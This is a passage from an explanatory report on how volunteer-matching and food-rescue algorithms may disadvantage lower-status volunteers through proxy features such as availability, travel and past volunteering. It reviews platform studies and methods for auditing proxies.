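| Volunteers | Low-income volunteers free on weekdays | Other volunteers free on weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| In work | 10 of 100 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Not in work | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Everyone | 170 of 300 (57%) | 310 of 700 (44%) |

Among people in work, the better-off are three times as likely to be free on weekdays, while income makes no difference among people without work. Yet across the whole platform, low-income volunteers are more likely to be free on weekdays, because two-thirds of them are not in work.

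If the platform shortlists everyone who is free on weekdays, its overall match rates will favour low-income volunteers, and an auditor who checks only those rates will find nothing wrong. A care assistant who wants to volunteer will still lose out to an office worker with flexible hours. Splitting the results by employment status would reveal this, but a platform that doesn't ask about income may not ask about jobs either. Age is a rough substitute, since most people over 70 have retired.

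The choice of status measure can also reverse the result. If many of the retired volunteers are former teachers on modest pensions, weekday availability may favour low-status volunteers if the auditor measures status by income, but high-status volunteers if the auditor uses education.

The mix of volunteers' ages also differs between countries. In AmeriCorps data for the United States, the formal volunteering rate among adults peaked at 27.0% for people aged 45 to 54 and was 23.2% for those in their sixties. An American platform might therefore have more volunteers with jobs than an English one, so the same question about availability would reveal different things about status on each. Within a country, the volunteers in a corporate scheme and a charity shop will differ even more.

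### Remote availability

Online volunteering has the clearest link to education of any feature in these surveys. In the 2023 American wave, the first to ask about it, 18% of formal volunteers served at least partly online, but only about 1% served entirely online. AmeriCorps' *Spotlighting the 2023 Civic Engagement and Volunteering (CEV) Supplement Series* (2024) reports that about 69% of those who served at least partly online had a college degree, against 48% of those who served only in person.

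Together these figures imply that about 24% of volunteers with a degree did some of their service online, compared with about 12% of those without one. A model that favoured people based only on a record of online volunteering would therefore favour graduates by about two to one. The feature is a poor way to tell whether an individual has a degree, because 31% of the people who served online had none.

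The survey recorded what people did, not what they were able or willing to do. Someone without a degree might have had a slow connection and no laptop, or might have been willing to work online but volunteered at a soup kitchen, where the work had to be done in person. Graduates may also be more likely to hold committee roles, which moved online easily. A trustee who joined a single meeting by video would count as having served partly online.

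Lending laptops would help in the first case, but in the second, the platform would need to offer different online roles, such as phoning people who live alone.

If a charity removed online roles, or ignored people's preference for them, to reduce its gap between graduates and everyone else, it could do more harm than good because it might lose some of the people it most wanted to include. People living with a disability were 13% of the American population but 9% of formal volunteers, and those who volunteered were slightly more likely than other volunteers to serve online (20% compared with 18%). Online roles also spare people the cost of travel.

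### Travel and car access

Points of Light found that lower-income respondents were "significantly more likely" to cite cost, transportation and health as barriers. This is the most direct survey evidence that travel is harder for poorer volunteers, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. It also can't distinguish people who had no car from people who had one but couldn't afford petrol.

A matching model has no data on bus fares, but it may have the distance to a role, whether the volunteer reports owning a car, or a history of declined trips. The English data suggests that distance alone is a poor guide to status. People in rural areas, who generally have further to travel, were more likely to volunteer formally every month than people in towns and cities (21% against 16%). Many of them probably have cars. Five miles is a short drive but a long way to carry supplies by bus, so distance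 and car access together may reveal more about status than either alone.

Car ownership does not always indicate a higher income. A well-paid lawyer in central London may not bother with a car, while a low-paid carer in a village may need one to get to work. National figures for car ownership by income average over these local differences, so they may mislead a platform that operates in one city.

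A volunteer's location gives information about their status even when volunteering involves no travel. England's Index of Multiple Deprivation combines seven aspects of an area, including income, employment and education, so anyone with a postcode can look up the area's official deprivation score. The *Community Life Survey* compares only the most and least deprived tenths of areas, where volunteering rates differ by about two to one. Its commentary doesn't show whether the rate changes steadily between them.

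Larger areas are much less informative. Of the 296 local authorities in the survey, 197 had volunteering rates in line with the English average. The lowest rate, 8%, was in the City of London, a rich district where few people live. An auditor who compared volunteers by local authority could easily miss differences between streets.

### Past volunteering

Many models use volunteering history, which usually covers formal volunteering (unpaid help through an organisation) but not informal help, such as looking after a neighbour's children or collecting someone's shopping.

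This omission greatly affects who appears experienced. In the American table by education, people with a graduate degree were about three times as likely as high school graduates to have volunteered formally, but only 1.4 times as likely to have helped neighbours informally. The English survey's figures are newer and cover people who volunteered at least once a month.

| Occupational class in England, 2024/25 | Formal | Informal | Either |
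|---|---|---|---|
| Higher managerial, administrative and professional | 21% | 25% | 37% |
| Intermediate | 16% | 24% | 33% |
| Never worked or long-term unemployed | 13% | 26% | 32% |
| Routine and manual | 11% | 23% | 29% |

People who had never worked or were long-term unemployed had the highest rate of informal help, though their lead over the professional group is too small to mean much. The survey also found no significant difference in informal help between the most and least deprived areas. A model given data only on formal volunteering will therefore tend to rate better-off people as more experienced, even though poorer people may have spent just as much time helping others.

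Some people's volunteering records come partly through their employers. In the 2023 American wave, 40% of people with jobs said their workplace had asked or encouraged them to volunteer or give to charity. An employee whose workplace organises a volunteering day can acquire a history without looking for a role. Offices can probably spare staff for an afternoon more easily than hospitals or supermarkets can, but the 40% figure combines all kinds of jobs.

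American volunteers served an average of 70 hours in the year to September 2023, but half served 24 hours or less. A small number of very active people pull up the average, and a model that counts completed shifts will give them most of the credit. People who served at least partly online averaged 95 hours, against 64 for those who served only in person. The online group were also more likely to have degrees, so a long record and a preference for remote work could both be proxies for having a degree.

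A platform could also ask about informal help. In England, counting informal as well as formal volunteering reduces the ratio of volunteering rates between the professional group and the routine and manual group from 1.9 to 1.3. The question would need careful wording, because people disagree about what volunteering is. In the Points of Light survey, 54% included mutual aid or helping neighbours in their definition, so people who have done the same things will give different answers to "Have you volunteered before?"

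Informal help is also hard to verify, because a charity can't get a reference from a neighbour as easily as from another charity. These surveys don't address whether informal help predicts reliability. Someone who has driven a neighbour to dialysis every week for two years seems likely to be reliable on a food delivery route, but a platform would have to test that on its own volunteers.

### Who registers, and what the model does

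A platform's volunteers can differ greatly from volunteers nationally. WHYY reports that slightly more than half of the 15,000 people who volunteered for Crisis Text Line in 2023, answering text messages from people in distress, were aged 18 to 25. In the national survey for the same year, only 7% of people who served at least partly online were aged 16 to 24. An estimate of the Crisis Text Line volunteers' ages based on the national figures would have been badly wrong, and an estimate of their incomes could be just as wrong.

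Part of the difference arises before registration. In the Points of Light survey, 82% of respondents said friends were one way they got involved in volunteering, and 44% said they had decided not to sign up for something because they weren't sure they would belong. People who never sign up leave no record on the platform. Those who do sign up may be unusual for their group, such as the few low-income volunteers who join a scheme for professionals because they have professional qualifications.

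The way a scheme selects volunteers can weaken or remove a proxy for status. If a scheme accepts only graduates, an auditor can't infer differences in status among its members from whether they have a degree, however strongly degrees correlate with income in the population. The name of the university might still be informative.

Surveys can show what a feature reveals about status (its proxy capacity) but not how a particular model uses it. For example, differences in education or past volunteering couldn't affect the order of VolunteerMatch's original list, but a model that learns from past sign-ups might rely heavily on them. Two platforms could therefore collect identical profiles from the same volunteers and still have very different match rates.

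## Evidence from working volunteer platforms

The best evidence on how matching models behave in practice comes from researchers who worked with three American platforms: VolunteerMatch, 412 Food Rescue and Food Rescue U.S. They tested software that ranks roles or sends notifications, and measured how well it served charities and neighbourhoods. None of them compared volunteers of different socioeconomic status, so their results provide only indirect evidence about status.

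### VolunteerMatch's new ranking

VolunteerMatch originally ordered its list by distance and recency, which kept the same few roles at the top, and those roles got the sign-ups. Each page held 25 roles, so people saw a charity's role on the second page only if they clicked through.

The replacement, SmartSort, gives each role an appeal score of up to 10, based on distance and recency, and then lowers the score for every sign-up in the past seven days. The formula in *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* works out as

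score = appeal × (1 − e^(*cZ* − 1)) / (1 − e^(−1)),

where *Z* is the number of recent sign-ups and *c* sets the size of the penalty. VolunteerMatch used a *c* of 1/12. A role with an appeal of 10 therefore drops to about 9.5 after one sign-up, 6.2 after six and zero after twelve.

The researchers chose this penalty partly by comparing two Dallas zip codes. In the city centre, the last role on the first page had an average appeal of 9.81, so a single sign-up would push a top role onto the second page and bring in another role less than a mile away. On the outskirts, the last role on the first page scored only 9.33, so the top role would stay on the first page after a sign-up. A harsher penalty of 1/5 would cut the top role's score to 8.7 after one sign-up. On the outskirts, that would push it off the first page, and its replacement might be six miles away. The researchers chose the milder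 penalty to avoid losing sign-ups, but it also suits people without cars.

VolunteerMatch introduced SmartSort in Dallas–Fort Worth in May 2022, and across Southern California in stages between November 2022 and January 2023. The researchers compared the ten weeks before each change with the ten weeks after. Their controls were Houston and the San Francisco–San Jose area, which kept the old ranking. The table gives weekly averages.

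| Region | Ranking in second period | Roles with at least one sign-up | Change | All sign-ups | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas–Fort Worth | SmartSort | 183 to 222 | +21.5% | 262 to 309 | +18.0% |
| Houston | Old | 118 to 133 | +12.3% | 151 to 180 | +19.0% |
| Southern California | SmartSort | 851 to 1,035 | +21.6% | 1,259 to 1,504 | +19.5% |
| San Francisco–San Jose | Old | 359 to 404 | +12.7% | 545 to 656 | +20.4% |

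Volunteering rose everywhere because of the season, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate SmartSort's effect. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change in the control region, which leaves 9.2 percentage points in Dallas (21.5 minus 12.3) and 8.9 in California. The researchers' regressions give similar results, which *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* summarises as an 8% increase in roles with at least one connection. If the effect were the same nationally, another 30,000 connections a year would go to roles that would otherwise have had none. VolunteerMatch has since made SmartSort its default, according to *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most* (Levitt, 2026).

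The 8% figure is fairly convincing, with two caveats. The method assumes that the two regions would have changed in parallel without SmartSort, but before the experiment the number of roles with sign-ups was already growing slightly faster in Dallas than in Houston (p = 0.051). The effect was also statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for total sign-ups, which vary a lot from week to week. That adjustment is reasonable because SmartSort had almost no correlation with total sign-ups. The strongest evidence for the result is a second experiment, which used a different control region and produced nearly the same number.

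The evidence that SmartSort did not reduce total sign-ups is weaker. The California estimate is a 1% fall with a standard error of about 7%, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 14% to a rise of the same size. "No significant decrease" is accurate, but it doesn't rule out a moderate decrease.

The extra coverage came mostly from crowded roles. In Southern California, the number of roles with three or more sign-ups in a week rose by 7%, compared with 43% in the control region. Dallas had a similar pattern. The benefit there seemed larger for roles in urban zip codes than in rural ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

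These are the locations of the roles, and the people who signed up could have lived elsewhere. The researchers had counts of visitors and browsing sessions for whole cities but not for zip codes, so they couldn't calculate how often people from poorer neighbourhoods found a role. An earlier study of the same site, *Online Algorithms for Matching Platforms with Multi-Channel Traffic*, also relied on records of roles and device sessions. Researchers can learn little about a person from a session, particularly if several people share a laptop.

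The SmartSort study uses income only as regional medians, which help show whether the regions are comparable. Dallas and Houston had similar medians, at $54,747 and $53,600. The medians for Southern California and the San Francisco area were $78,000 and $120,000, a large difference that matters if richer and poorer people respond differently to a new ranking.

### How 412 Food Rescue chooses whom to notify

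412 Food Rescue knows much more about its volunteers, because they claim trips through its own app. *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes how it used to find a driver. The app first notified volunteers within five miles. If nobody claimed the trip within 15 minutes, it notified everyone available in that time slot. If the trip was still unclaimed when only an hour remained to collect the food, a dispatcher phoned regular volunteers they knew.

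Shi and colleagues built a model to warn the dispatcher about trips that were likely to go unclaimed. They trained it on trips from May to December 2018 and tested it on trips from January to May 2019.

| Type of feature | What the model used |
|---|---|
| Trip | Travel time and distance, weight of the food, time of day, time slot |
| Weather | Average temperature, rain, snow |
| Nearby volunteers | How many had done a trip in the area and were free in that slot, and how many of them had a vehicle |
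| Tested and dropped | Average household income, vehicles |

Given one trip that volunteers claimed and one that they didn't, the model ranked the pair correctly about 81% of the time. Adding household income did not improve its predictions, but that is only mildly reassuring. Income may have been unrelated to whether volunteers claimed a trip, or other features may already have served as proxies for it. The number of nearby volunteers with vehicles is an obvious candidate for such a proxy.

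This model predicts whether anyone will take a trip but doesn't choose volunteers. It would flag a neighbourhood with few cars, and the dispatcher might then give that neighbourhood more attention. A model that used the same information to decide whom to invite could disadvantage volunteers without cars.

Shi and colleagues also looked for better timing. One of their two suggested schemes would notify volunteers within 5.5 miles first and have the dispatcher wait until 32.5 minutes before the deadline to intervene, instead of an hour. They projected 24% fewer interventions by the dispatcher and 2% more notifications. The scheme was meant to save labour, but it would also give other volunteers nearly half an hour longer to claim a trip before it went to somebody the dispatcher already knew. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports that 412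 Food Rescue has adopted the recommended actions from this line of work.

The separate recommender that notifies likely claimants also diversifies its recommendations, and it decides whom to notify without knowing which trips will come up later. On historical data, its hit ratio was 73%, compared with 44% for the previous method. In recommender research, a hit usually means that the recommended list included the person who made the choice, which here would be the volunteer who claimed the trip.

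A model can have a high hit ratio and a large status gap. If better-off volunteers claimed 90 of the last 100 trips and low-status volunteers claimed the other ten, a model that would have notified the eventual claimant for 73 of the first group's trips and none of the second group's would score 73%. The test also counts only the volunteer who claimed each trip as correct, so a model gets no credit for finding someone who would gladly have driven but didn't hear about the trip in time.

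The randomised trial is better evidence because it observed how people responded to real notifications. Shi, in *AI-based Volunteer Engagement for Crowdsourcing Food Rescue Platforms*, describes it as a partnership with Food Rescue Hero, a network of food rescue platforms. The recommender significantly improved both the claim rate (the share of trips that volunteers claim) and the hit rate. More claimed trips mean more food delivered, which is a good reason to use the system. But the claim rate is an average over trips, so it can rise whether the new claims come from a wide range of volunteers or a handful of regulars.

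Feeding America's redesign suggests one way to reduce the advantage of replying quickly. Under the researchers' proposal, several food agencies receive an offer at once and have 45 minutes to reply. If more than one accepts, a ranking rule decides between them. According to Levitt, this reduced food waste and distributed food more equally between agencies in simulations. A volunteer platform could similarly collect replies before assigning a trip, but the window would need to be long enough for someone on a shift to check their phone. Feeding America adopted the shorter reply time but only some of the other recommendations, and a shorter deadline alone could hurt agencies with few staff.

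### Moving notifications between regions

The recommender worked much better in some places than in others. Tang and colleagues, citing earlier research on the platform, report a completion rate of almost 90% in areas such as downtown Pittsburgh and 40% in some outer suburbs. The downtown region also has far more volunteers nearby, with 720 at an average of 7.7 km from their trips, compared with 85 at an average of 10.6 km in the least popular region, in the northwest. Tang and colleagues argue that notification algorithms make such disparities worse, but the two completion rates don't show how much of the gap existed before the algorithm.

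Their solution, the Contextual Budget Bandit, gives regions different allowances for notifications. (A bandit, named after slot machines, is a mathematical model for choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards.) Each volunteer is either active or inactive, and a notification can change which. Earlier versions allow the same number of notifications for every trip. The new one requires only that the average stay within the budget *B*:

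*f*₁*B*₁ + *f*₂*B*₂ + … ≤ *B*,

where *f*₁ is the first region's share of trips and *B*₁ is the number of notifications allowed for each trip there.

For example, suppose a platform can send an average of 50 notifications per trip, and 60% of its trips are in the city centre, 30% in the inner suburbs and 10% in the outer suburbs. If the platform cut the centre's allowance from 50 to 40, it could raise the outer suburbs' allowance from 50 to 110 without changing the inner suburbs'. The increase is six times the size of the cut because the centre has six times as many trips as the outer suburbs.

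Flexible allowances don't favour neglected regions on their own. Software that maximises the total reward, which in this model comes from notifying active volunteers, may save its notifications for places where people are most likely to respond. In the simulations, downtown still dominated when Tang and colleagues set no fairness requirement. Support moved to the suburbs, and especially to the northwest, only when they added one. Their fairness index is

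lowest average reward per trip in any region ÷ average reward per trip overall.

An index of 1 means that every region does equally well. Suppose the reward is completion, and 70% of trips have a completion rate of 90% while the other 30% have a rate of 40%. The overall rate is then 75%, and the index is 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53. A platform with these rates would meet a minimum index of 50%, one of the levels Tang and colleagues illustrate, without changing anything.

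A stricter fairness requirement lowers the total reward. The paper plots this trade-off as a curve, so a platform's operators have to decide how many claims they would give up in the centre to gain some in the suburbs. Computing time is also a constraint. The algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best allowances did not finish within 12 hours on a case with 1,000 volunteers and three regions. A simpler method took less than a minute and came close to the best results on real food rescue data, although it can do noticeably worse in unfavourable cases.

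All of these results come from simulations in which Tang and colleagues drew samples of 50 volunteers from a pool of more than 500,000, using real locations and other attributes, and modelled how they would respond. Actual volunteers in the northwest might tire of the extra notifications faster than modelled, because so few people share them.

### What past claims reveal at Food Rescue U.S.

Records from Food Rescue U.S. are the clearest evidence that a volunteering history contains information about a person's schedule and location. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the records for 2017 and 2018 cover more than 35,000 donations and 1,652 volunteers, or about 21 donations per volunteer.

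Manshadi and Rodilitz examined the completed trips of the five most active volunteers in each of two locations. They used principal component analysis to condense each trip's many characteristics into three numbers, then plotted each trip as a point. Each volunteer's trips tended to cluster together. For one volunteer, more than 90% of trips fell within a cube that took up less than a tenth of the plotted space. Manshadi and Rodilitz interpret the clusters as preferences for certain places and times.

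A platform can use volunteers' past trips to predict when they are free, which helps it avoid asking a Saturday volunteer about Tuesday trips. Deleting the availability field from a model's data therefore wouldn't remove the information, because the model could still infer that someone whose last 30 trips were all on weekday mornings is usually free then.

These patterns may not reflect preferences, because people can only claim trips that fit around their jobs and transport. A woman who always collects from the bakery at the end of her street might like the bakery, or she might not have a car. The model would learn to offer her the same short trip in either case. If she later bought a car, its recommendations could take a while to change, because it would rarely offer her longer trips.

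The analysis also covers only the most active volunteers. Someone with two completed trips shows hardly any pattern, so a model has to rely more on other information or on what similar people did. If low-status volunteers have shorter records, the model's predictions for them will be less certain, and it may pass them over for people whose behaviour it can predict confidently.

Food Rescue U.S. lets some volunteers adopt a recurring donation and collect it every week. *Commitment on Volunteer Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) models when a platform should allow this, and shows that it should do so fully if adoption leads to relatively more engagement. The best policy can differ between groups of volunteers. To illustrate the model, the researchers suggest that professionals may be more likely to adopt a donation and may lose interest without one, while students may prefer one-off trips. They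 didn't measure this difference, but if it is real, a policy that suits professionals could give them most of the weekly slots.

### What volunteer managers told researchers

Platform data leaves out anyone who never managed to register, but volunteer managers sometimes meet these people. In 2021, researchers at Arizona State University asked managers about technology and access in 33 online focus groups. The groups included 181 certified volunteer administrators in the United States and Canada, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

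Many of the managers said going online had removed barriers. People who lived far away, had no transport or had limited mobility could attend an orientation or volunteer from home. One medical charity in Manitoba planned to keep its orientations online permanently because people from out of town could see what the work involved before committing.

The same change shut other people out. A manager at an Oregon library said that volunteers now needed a device and an internet connection, whereas before they could have used the library's computers. Another manager described households with one or two devices, which children needed for school and parents needed for work. In Colorado, a programme for low-income people aged 55 and over had run on paper, from the application form to the timesheets. Its manager said that many of the volunteers couldn't get to a computer and that many didn't want to.

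Language was a barrier too. A manager in Ontario pointed out that the sign-up process in her charity's volunteer management system, Better Impact, was entirely in English. Someone who would make an excellent Punjabi interpreter could give up on the form before reaching the question about languages.

These accounts are managers' impressions from the first part of the pandemic, when charities had little time to plan, and they don't show how many people each barrier excluded. They are still good reason for an auditor to examine the registration process. If low-income people abandon a form halfway through, the platform loses them even if match rates among registered volunteers are equal.

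### Fairness to regions and the lack of a status audit

Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes a tool that helps staff send donations to newer or underserved nonprofits. Like SmartSort and the Contextual Budget Bandit, the tool concerns fairness to those who need volunteers or food.

Equalizing notification rates across regions wouldn't necessarily make a platform fair to volunteers. Suppose half the volunteers in every region have low socioeconomic status, and the platform notifies 30% of them and 60% of the others. Every region would have a notification rate of 45%, so an audit comparing regions would find no difference.

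A region isn't a measure of status either. Outer suburbs can be rich or poor, and one of Tang and colleagues' regions may well contain both expensive houses and cheap flats. If a city's low-income volunteers live mostly near the centre, moving notifications to the suburbs could reduce their share of notifications. Data on smaller areas can support a rough estimate of status, but the downtown and suburban figures are much too coarse for that.

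None of the studies of these three platforms reports match rates by volunteers' income, education, occupation or family background. A platform may have compared these rates privately. The lack of a published comparison is not evidence that the rates are equal.

Some platforms are closer than others to being able to do such an audit. The SmartSort researchers couldn't link city-level browsing data to individuals, but 412 Food Rescue's dataset already identified the volunteer who claimed each trip, and its app lets people mark the hours when they don't want notifications. If 412 Food Rescue also recorded who received each notification, it could calculate separate rates for notifications and claims, and compare people who were free at the same time. It would still need to find out, or at least estimate, which of those volunteers had low socioeconomic status.

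## Testing features against outside data

A platform can look for proxies without collecting volunteers' income or family background if it has a reference dataset, an outside source such as a national survey that records both socioeconomic status and features like the platform's. The auditor measures how well each feature predicts status among the people in that dataset. This shows the feature's proxy capacity, or how much it reveals about status. To find out whether a model relies on that information, the auditor also needs access to the model.

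### How to run the test

The auditor first has to match the platform's definitions to the survey's. A platform might ask whether a volunteer is free on Tuesday mornings, while a survey records only whether people work full time. These aren't equivalent, because a nurse who works full time on night shifts may be free on Tuesday mornings. If the platform stores full postcodes and the survey gives only the region, the test will understate how much location reveals about status. Some features have no counterpart in the survey. The national volunteering surveys don't list individual skills, for example, so an auditor would have to find another dataset for those or report them as untested. The auditor should also settle on a measure of status before seeing any results.

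Next, the auditor splits the respondents at random into two parts, trains a simple model on one part to predict status from a single feature, and checks its predictions on the other part. Without this check, rare values look more predictive than they are. If the survey has only one harbour pilot, a model trained on her record can "predict" her status perfectly, but one record is little evidence about other harbour pilots. The auditor repeats the test for every feature, then trains a model on all of them together.

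Suppose the reference dataset has the same proportions as the earlier invented shortlist. The professional skill appears on 20% of low-status profiles and 60% of the others, while 25% of low-status people and 50% of the others are free on weekdays. The score is the chance that the model correctly tells a random low-status person from a random better-off one, where 0.5 is guessing and ties count as half. The skill alone scores 0.700, weekday availability alone scores 0.625, and the two together score 0.755. Adding the skill to availability raises the score by 0.130, while adding availability to the skill raises it by only 0.055, so the skill ranks first.

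Ranking features by what each one adds can mislead when two of them hold the same information. The American census dataset Adult, used in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016), lists each person's education twice, once as a name and once as a number. Removing either field alone loses no information, so an auditor who removed one at a time could conclude that education reveals nothing. The auditor should report each feature's score on its own as well as what it adds to the others, and test near-duplicates by removing them together.

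### Sharma's distributional proxy test

Correlation measures how closely the relationship between two variables follows a straight line. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the shape of the relationship. Both average over everyone in the data, so they can understate how much a single value reveals, such as "husband" in the earlier census example.

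Sharma proposes an alternative, the distributional proxy test. It divides a feature into regions, which are single values for a category and ranges for a number, and finds the region where the group makes up the largest share of people. The test flags the feature if

largest P(group | region of the feature) ≥ *T*, with *T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π).

Here π is the base rate and *B* is the Bayes factor the auditor requires as evidence. If 30% of people have low status and the auditor sets *B* to 3, then *T* is 0.9 / 1.6, or 0.56. The test flags any feature with a region where at least 56% of people have low status.

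The threshold depends on the base rate because a fixed one would treat groups unequally. Sharma points out that a 95% threshold requires a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

In the invented example, 46% of people without the skill and 39% of people who aren't free on weekdays have low status. Neither figure reaches the 56% threshold, so both features pass. But the auditor should also run the test for the better-off group, which has a base rate of 70% and therefore a threshold of 87.5%. Of the 480 people with the skill, 420 are better off, which is exactly 87.5%, so this test flags the skill. Having the skill is much stronger evidence of high status than lacking it is of low status. Matching models mostly raise people's scores for attributes they have, so an auditor who tested only for low status could miss the features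 that help better-off volunteers most.

The size of the regions matters too. Suppose a feature has no connection to status, and the auditor splits 1,000 respondents into 100 regions of ten. There is about a 99% chance that at least one region will contain six or more low-status people, enough to pass the 56% threshold. With ten regions of 100, a false alarm is extremely unlikely, but a small cluster of low-status people might go undetected within a larger region. Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval rather than with the raw share.

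Sharma tested the method on artificial data in which the group made up 20% of people. The table shows average results for three features, each built to have a Bayes factor of 19 in its most revealing region.

| Where the feature reveals the group | Largest group share in any region | Mutual information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, across its whole range | 0.81 | 0.204 | 0.57 |
| In one tenth of the records | 0.78 | 0.098 | 0.02 |
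| In a value that 1% of people have | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.16 |

The group shares are similar in all three cases, but the correlation almost vanishes in the second and the mutual information almost vanishes in the third. However, the threshold for a Bayes factor of 19 was 0.83, so even these features fell slightly short on average. Features with a Bayes factor of 40 exceeded it. An auditor should therefore look closely at features that narrowly miss the threshold.

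The second feature also suited the test because its revealing pocket filled exactly one of the ten regions. If the pocket had been split equally between two regions, the largest share would have been about 0.48, far below the threshold. Overlapping regions would avoid this problem, but they require a stronger correction for chance findings.

On the Adult data, again with a *B* of 19, the test flagged work in private households as a proxy for being female. Only 242 people did this work, but 94% were women. The mutual information between the two was just 0.004. The test also flagged being born in China as a proxy for the dataset's Asian-Pacific Islander group, which included 119 of the 122 people born there. Being born in the United States had over four times as much mutual information with that group because it applied to so many people, although only 1% of them belonged to the group.

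The third dataset, Folktables, comes from an American census survey. In the 2018 data for California, Sharma found that education was a proxy for the racial category "some other race alone", which made up 11.7% of people. With a *B* of 3, the threshold was 0.28. The group's share among people without a high school diploma was at least 0.29, which only narrowly exceeded the threshold, and about seven in ten people without a diploma belonged to other groups. A flagged feature is evidence about a person's group, but it may be far from enough to identify that group.

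None of these tests used socioeconomic status as the protected attribute. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Anyone can check the arithmetic and the public datasets, but a lender has a commercial interest in a method that lets it keep features it would otherwise remove.

### Complex proxies and learned representations

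Testing one feature at a time can't detect a proxy formed by a combination of features. In the invented example, the skill and weekday availability each pass the test for low status. But of the 320 people with neither, 180 are of low status. That is 56.25%, exactly the threshold, so the two features would fail as a pair.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Thirty features make 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, and each combination splits the respondents into smaller groups, where chance findings are more common. The model trained on all the features together is a better safeguard. If it predicts status well although no single feature does, the auditor knows that some combination of features acts as a proxy, but not which features form it.

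Some matching software makes this harder by converting a whole profile into a list of numbers, called a learned representation, before scoring anyone. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so a reviewer can't inspect them as they would a job title. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, tested whether withheld information can reappear in such representations. They took about 27,000 American census records and removed income, age, capital gains and every column whose correlation with any of those three exceeded 0.3. The strongest remaining correlation with income was 0.12.

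They then trained a self-organising map, a grid of typical profiles adjusted until neighbouring profiles are similar. The map gives each person's record three numbers, two for its position on the grid and one for its distance from the nearest typical profile. That distance had a rank correlation of 0.69 with income and 0.83 with age, although neither attribute was an input to the map.

This effect depends heavily on the method. The best of five more common techniques reached only 0.28 for income and 0.36 for age, even when the researchers searched for the most revealing direction in each representation. Most matching software probably doesn't use self-organising maps, so the 0.69 shouldn't be taken as typical. Still, the experiment shows that weak proxies can together reveal income after the strongest single ones are removed. Bingham and colleagues studied only tables of data, so their experiment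 doesn't show what happens with text such as a motivation statement.

They give a formula for what this could mean for a model that uses the representation. If a number has correlation *r* with membership of a group that makes up a share *p* of people, the gap between the two groups' averages is

|*r*| / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) standard deviations.

When *r* is 0.48 and *p* is 0.3, the gap between the groups is about one standard deviation. A matching score proportional to the feature would have the same gap, while a score that ignored the feature would have no gap because of it.

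An auditor can test a learned representation like an ordinary feature, by running the survey respondents' records through the software and predicting socioeconomic status from the resulting values. This works only if the survey contains the software's inputs, and national surveys don't contain motivation statements.

### Whether the model relies on the information

Adler and colleagues measure how much a model relies on an attribute indirectly, without retraining the model or looking inside it. They alter the data so that the other features no longer reveal the attribute, then see how the model's predictions change.

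Suppose the typical low-status respondent has two years of committee experience and the typical better-off respondent has six. The auditor changes both values to four and does the same at every rank, so the most experienced tenth of each group also end up with matching values. People keep their order within their group, but years of experience no longer indicate which group they belong to. After adjusting the other features similarly, the auditor runs the model on the original and altered records. If few decisions change, the model made little use of the information about status in those features.

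For a model that predicted income from the Adult data, obscuring race in this way changed 8% of predictions, obscuring sex changed 13%, and obscuring education changed 35%. The data records education in two fields, once as a name and once as a number. An older method that scrambles one field and leaves the rest alone changed only 2% of predictions when it scrambled the named field, because the model could still use the numbered one.

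Counting changed predictions is also more practical for volunteer platforms than measuring the loss of accuracy, as Adler and colleagues originally did. Survey respondents have never claimed the platform's trips, so the auditor has no correct answers to compare the predictions with. A bigger difficulty is that the model needs all its usual inputs. A recommender that relies on someone's last 30 food deliveries can't score a survey respondent who has made none. The method also alters features one at a time, so it may not remove the information in a complex proxy.

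Auditors who can read the model's code can look for calculations inside it that act as proxies. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as an intermediate calculation that is both strongly associated with the protected attribute and able to change the outcome. The calculation's influence is the chance that a decision would change if its result were replaced with that of another person chosen at random. In the invented shortlist, which requires both the skill and free weekdays, swapping the skill changes 21% of decisions and swapping availability changes 24%. If a model received the skill but never used it, the skill's influence would be zero.

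Examining how a model works can reveal proxies that match rates don't show. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that lends to people in white neighbourhoods and also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan. Offers no longer differ by race, but the bank still uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race. A food rescue platform could similarly notify better-off volunteers about trips that suit them and poorer volunteers about trips they are unlikely to want. Both groups could receive notifications at the same rate while most of the useful invitations went to better-off volunteers.

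The method can also show which part of a model to change. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, on the Adult data without gender. The first question in the tree was about the person's relationship to others in the household, which largely revealed gender. Their repair procedure replaced a later question about years of education with a fixed answer, which greatly reduced the influence of the first question. The companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), uses the same approach to restrict the use of private information.

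A person still has to decide which uses are acceptable. A decision tree for a small Japanese credit dataset first split applicants by whether they had a job, which was associated with gender. Datta and colleagues note that a lender might have a legitimate reason to ask about employment. A food bank seems less likely to have one when someone volunteers to pack boxes.

The search can miss many weak proxies scattered through a model, and the 2017 version didn't handle large neural networks. Like the audit of indirect influence, it needs records that include the protected attribute. A platform whose model can't run on survey data would have to ask its own volunteers about their socioeconomic status or estimate it.

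### Removing, adjusting or keeping a feature

Lenders have had to decide for years which features their models can use, because American law prohibits discrimination in credit. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with people who do this work, including staff at regulated lenders and a former regulator. Many lenders sort features into red, yellow and green lists. Models can't use red features, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible connection to credit.

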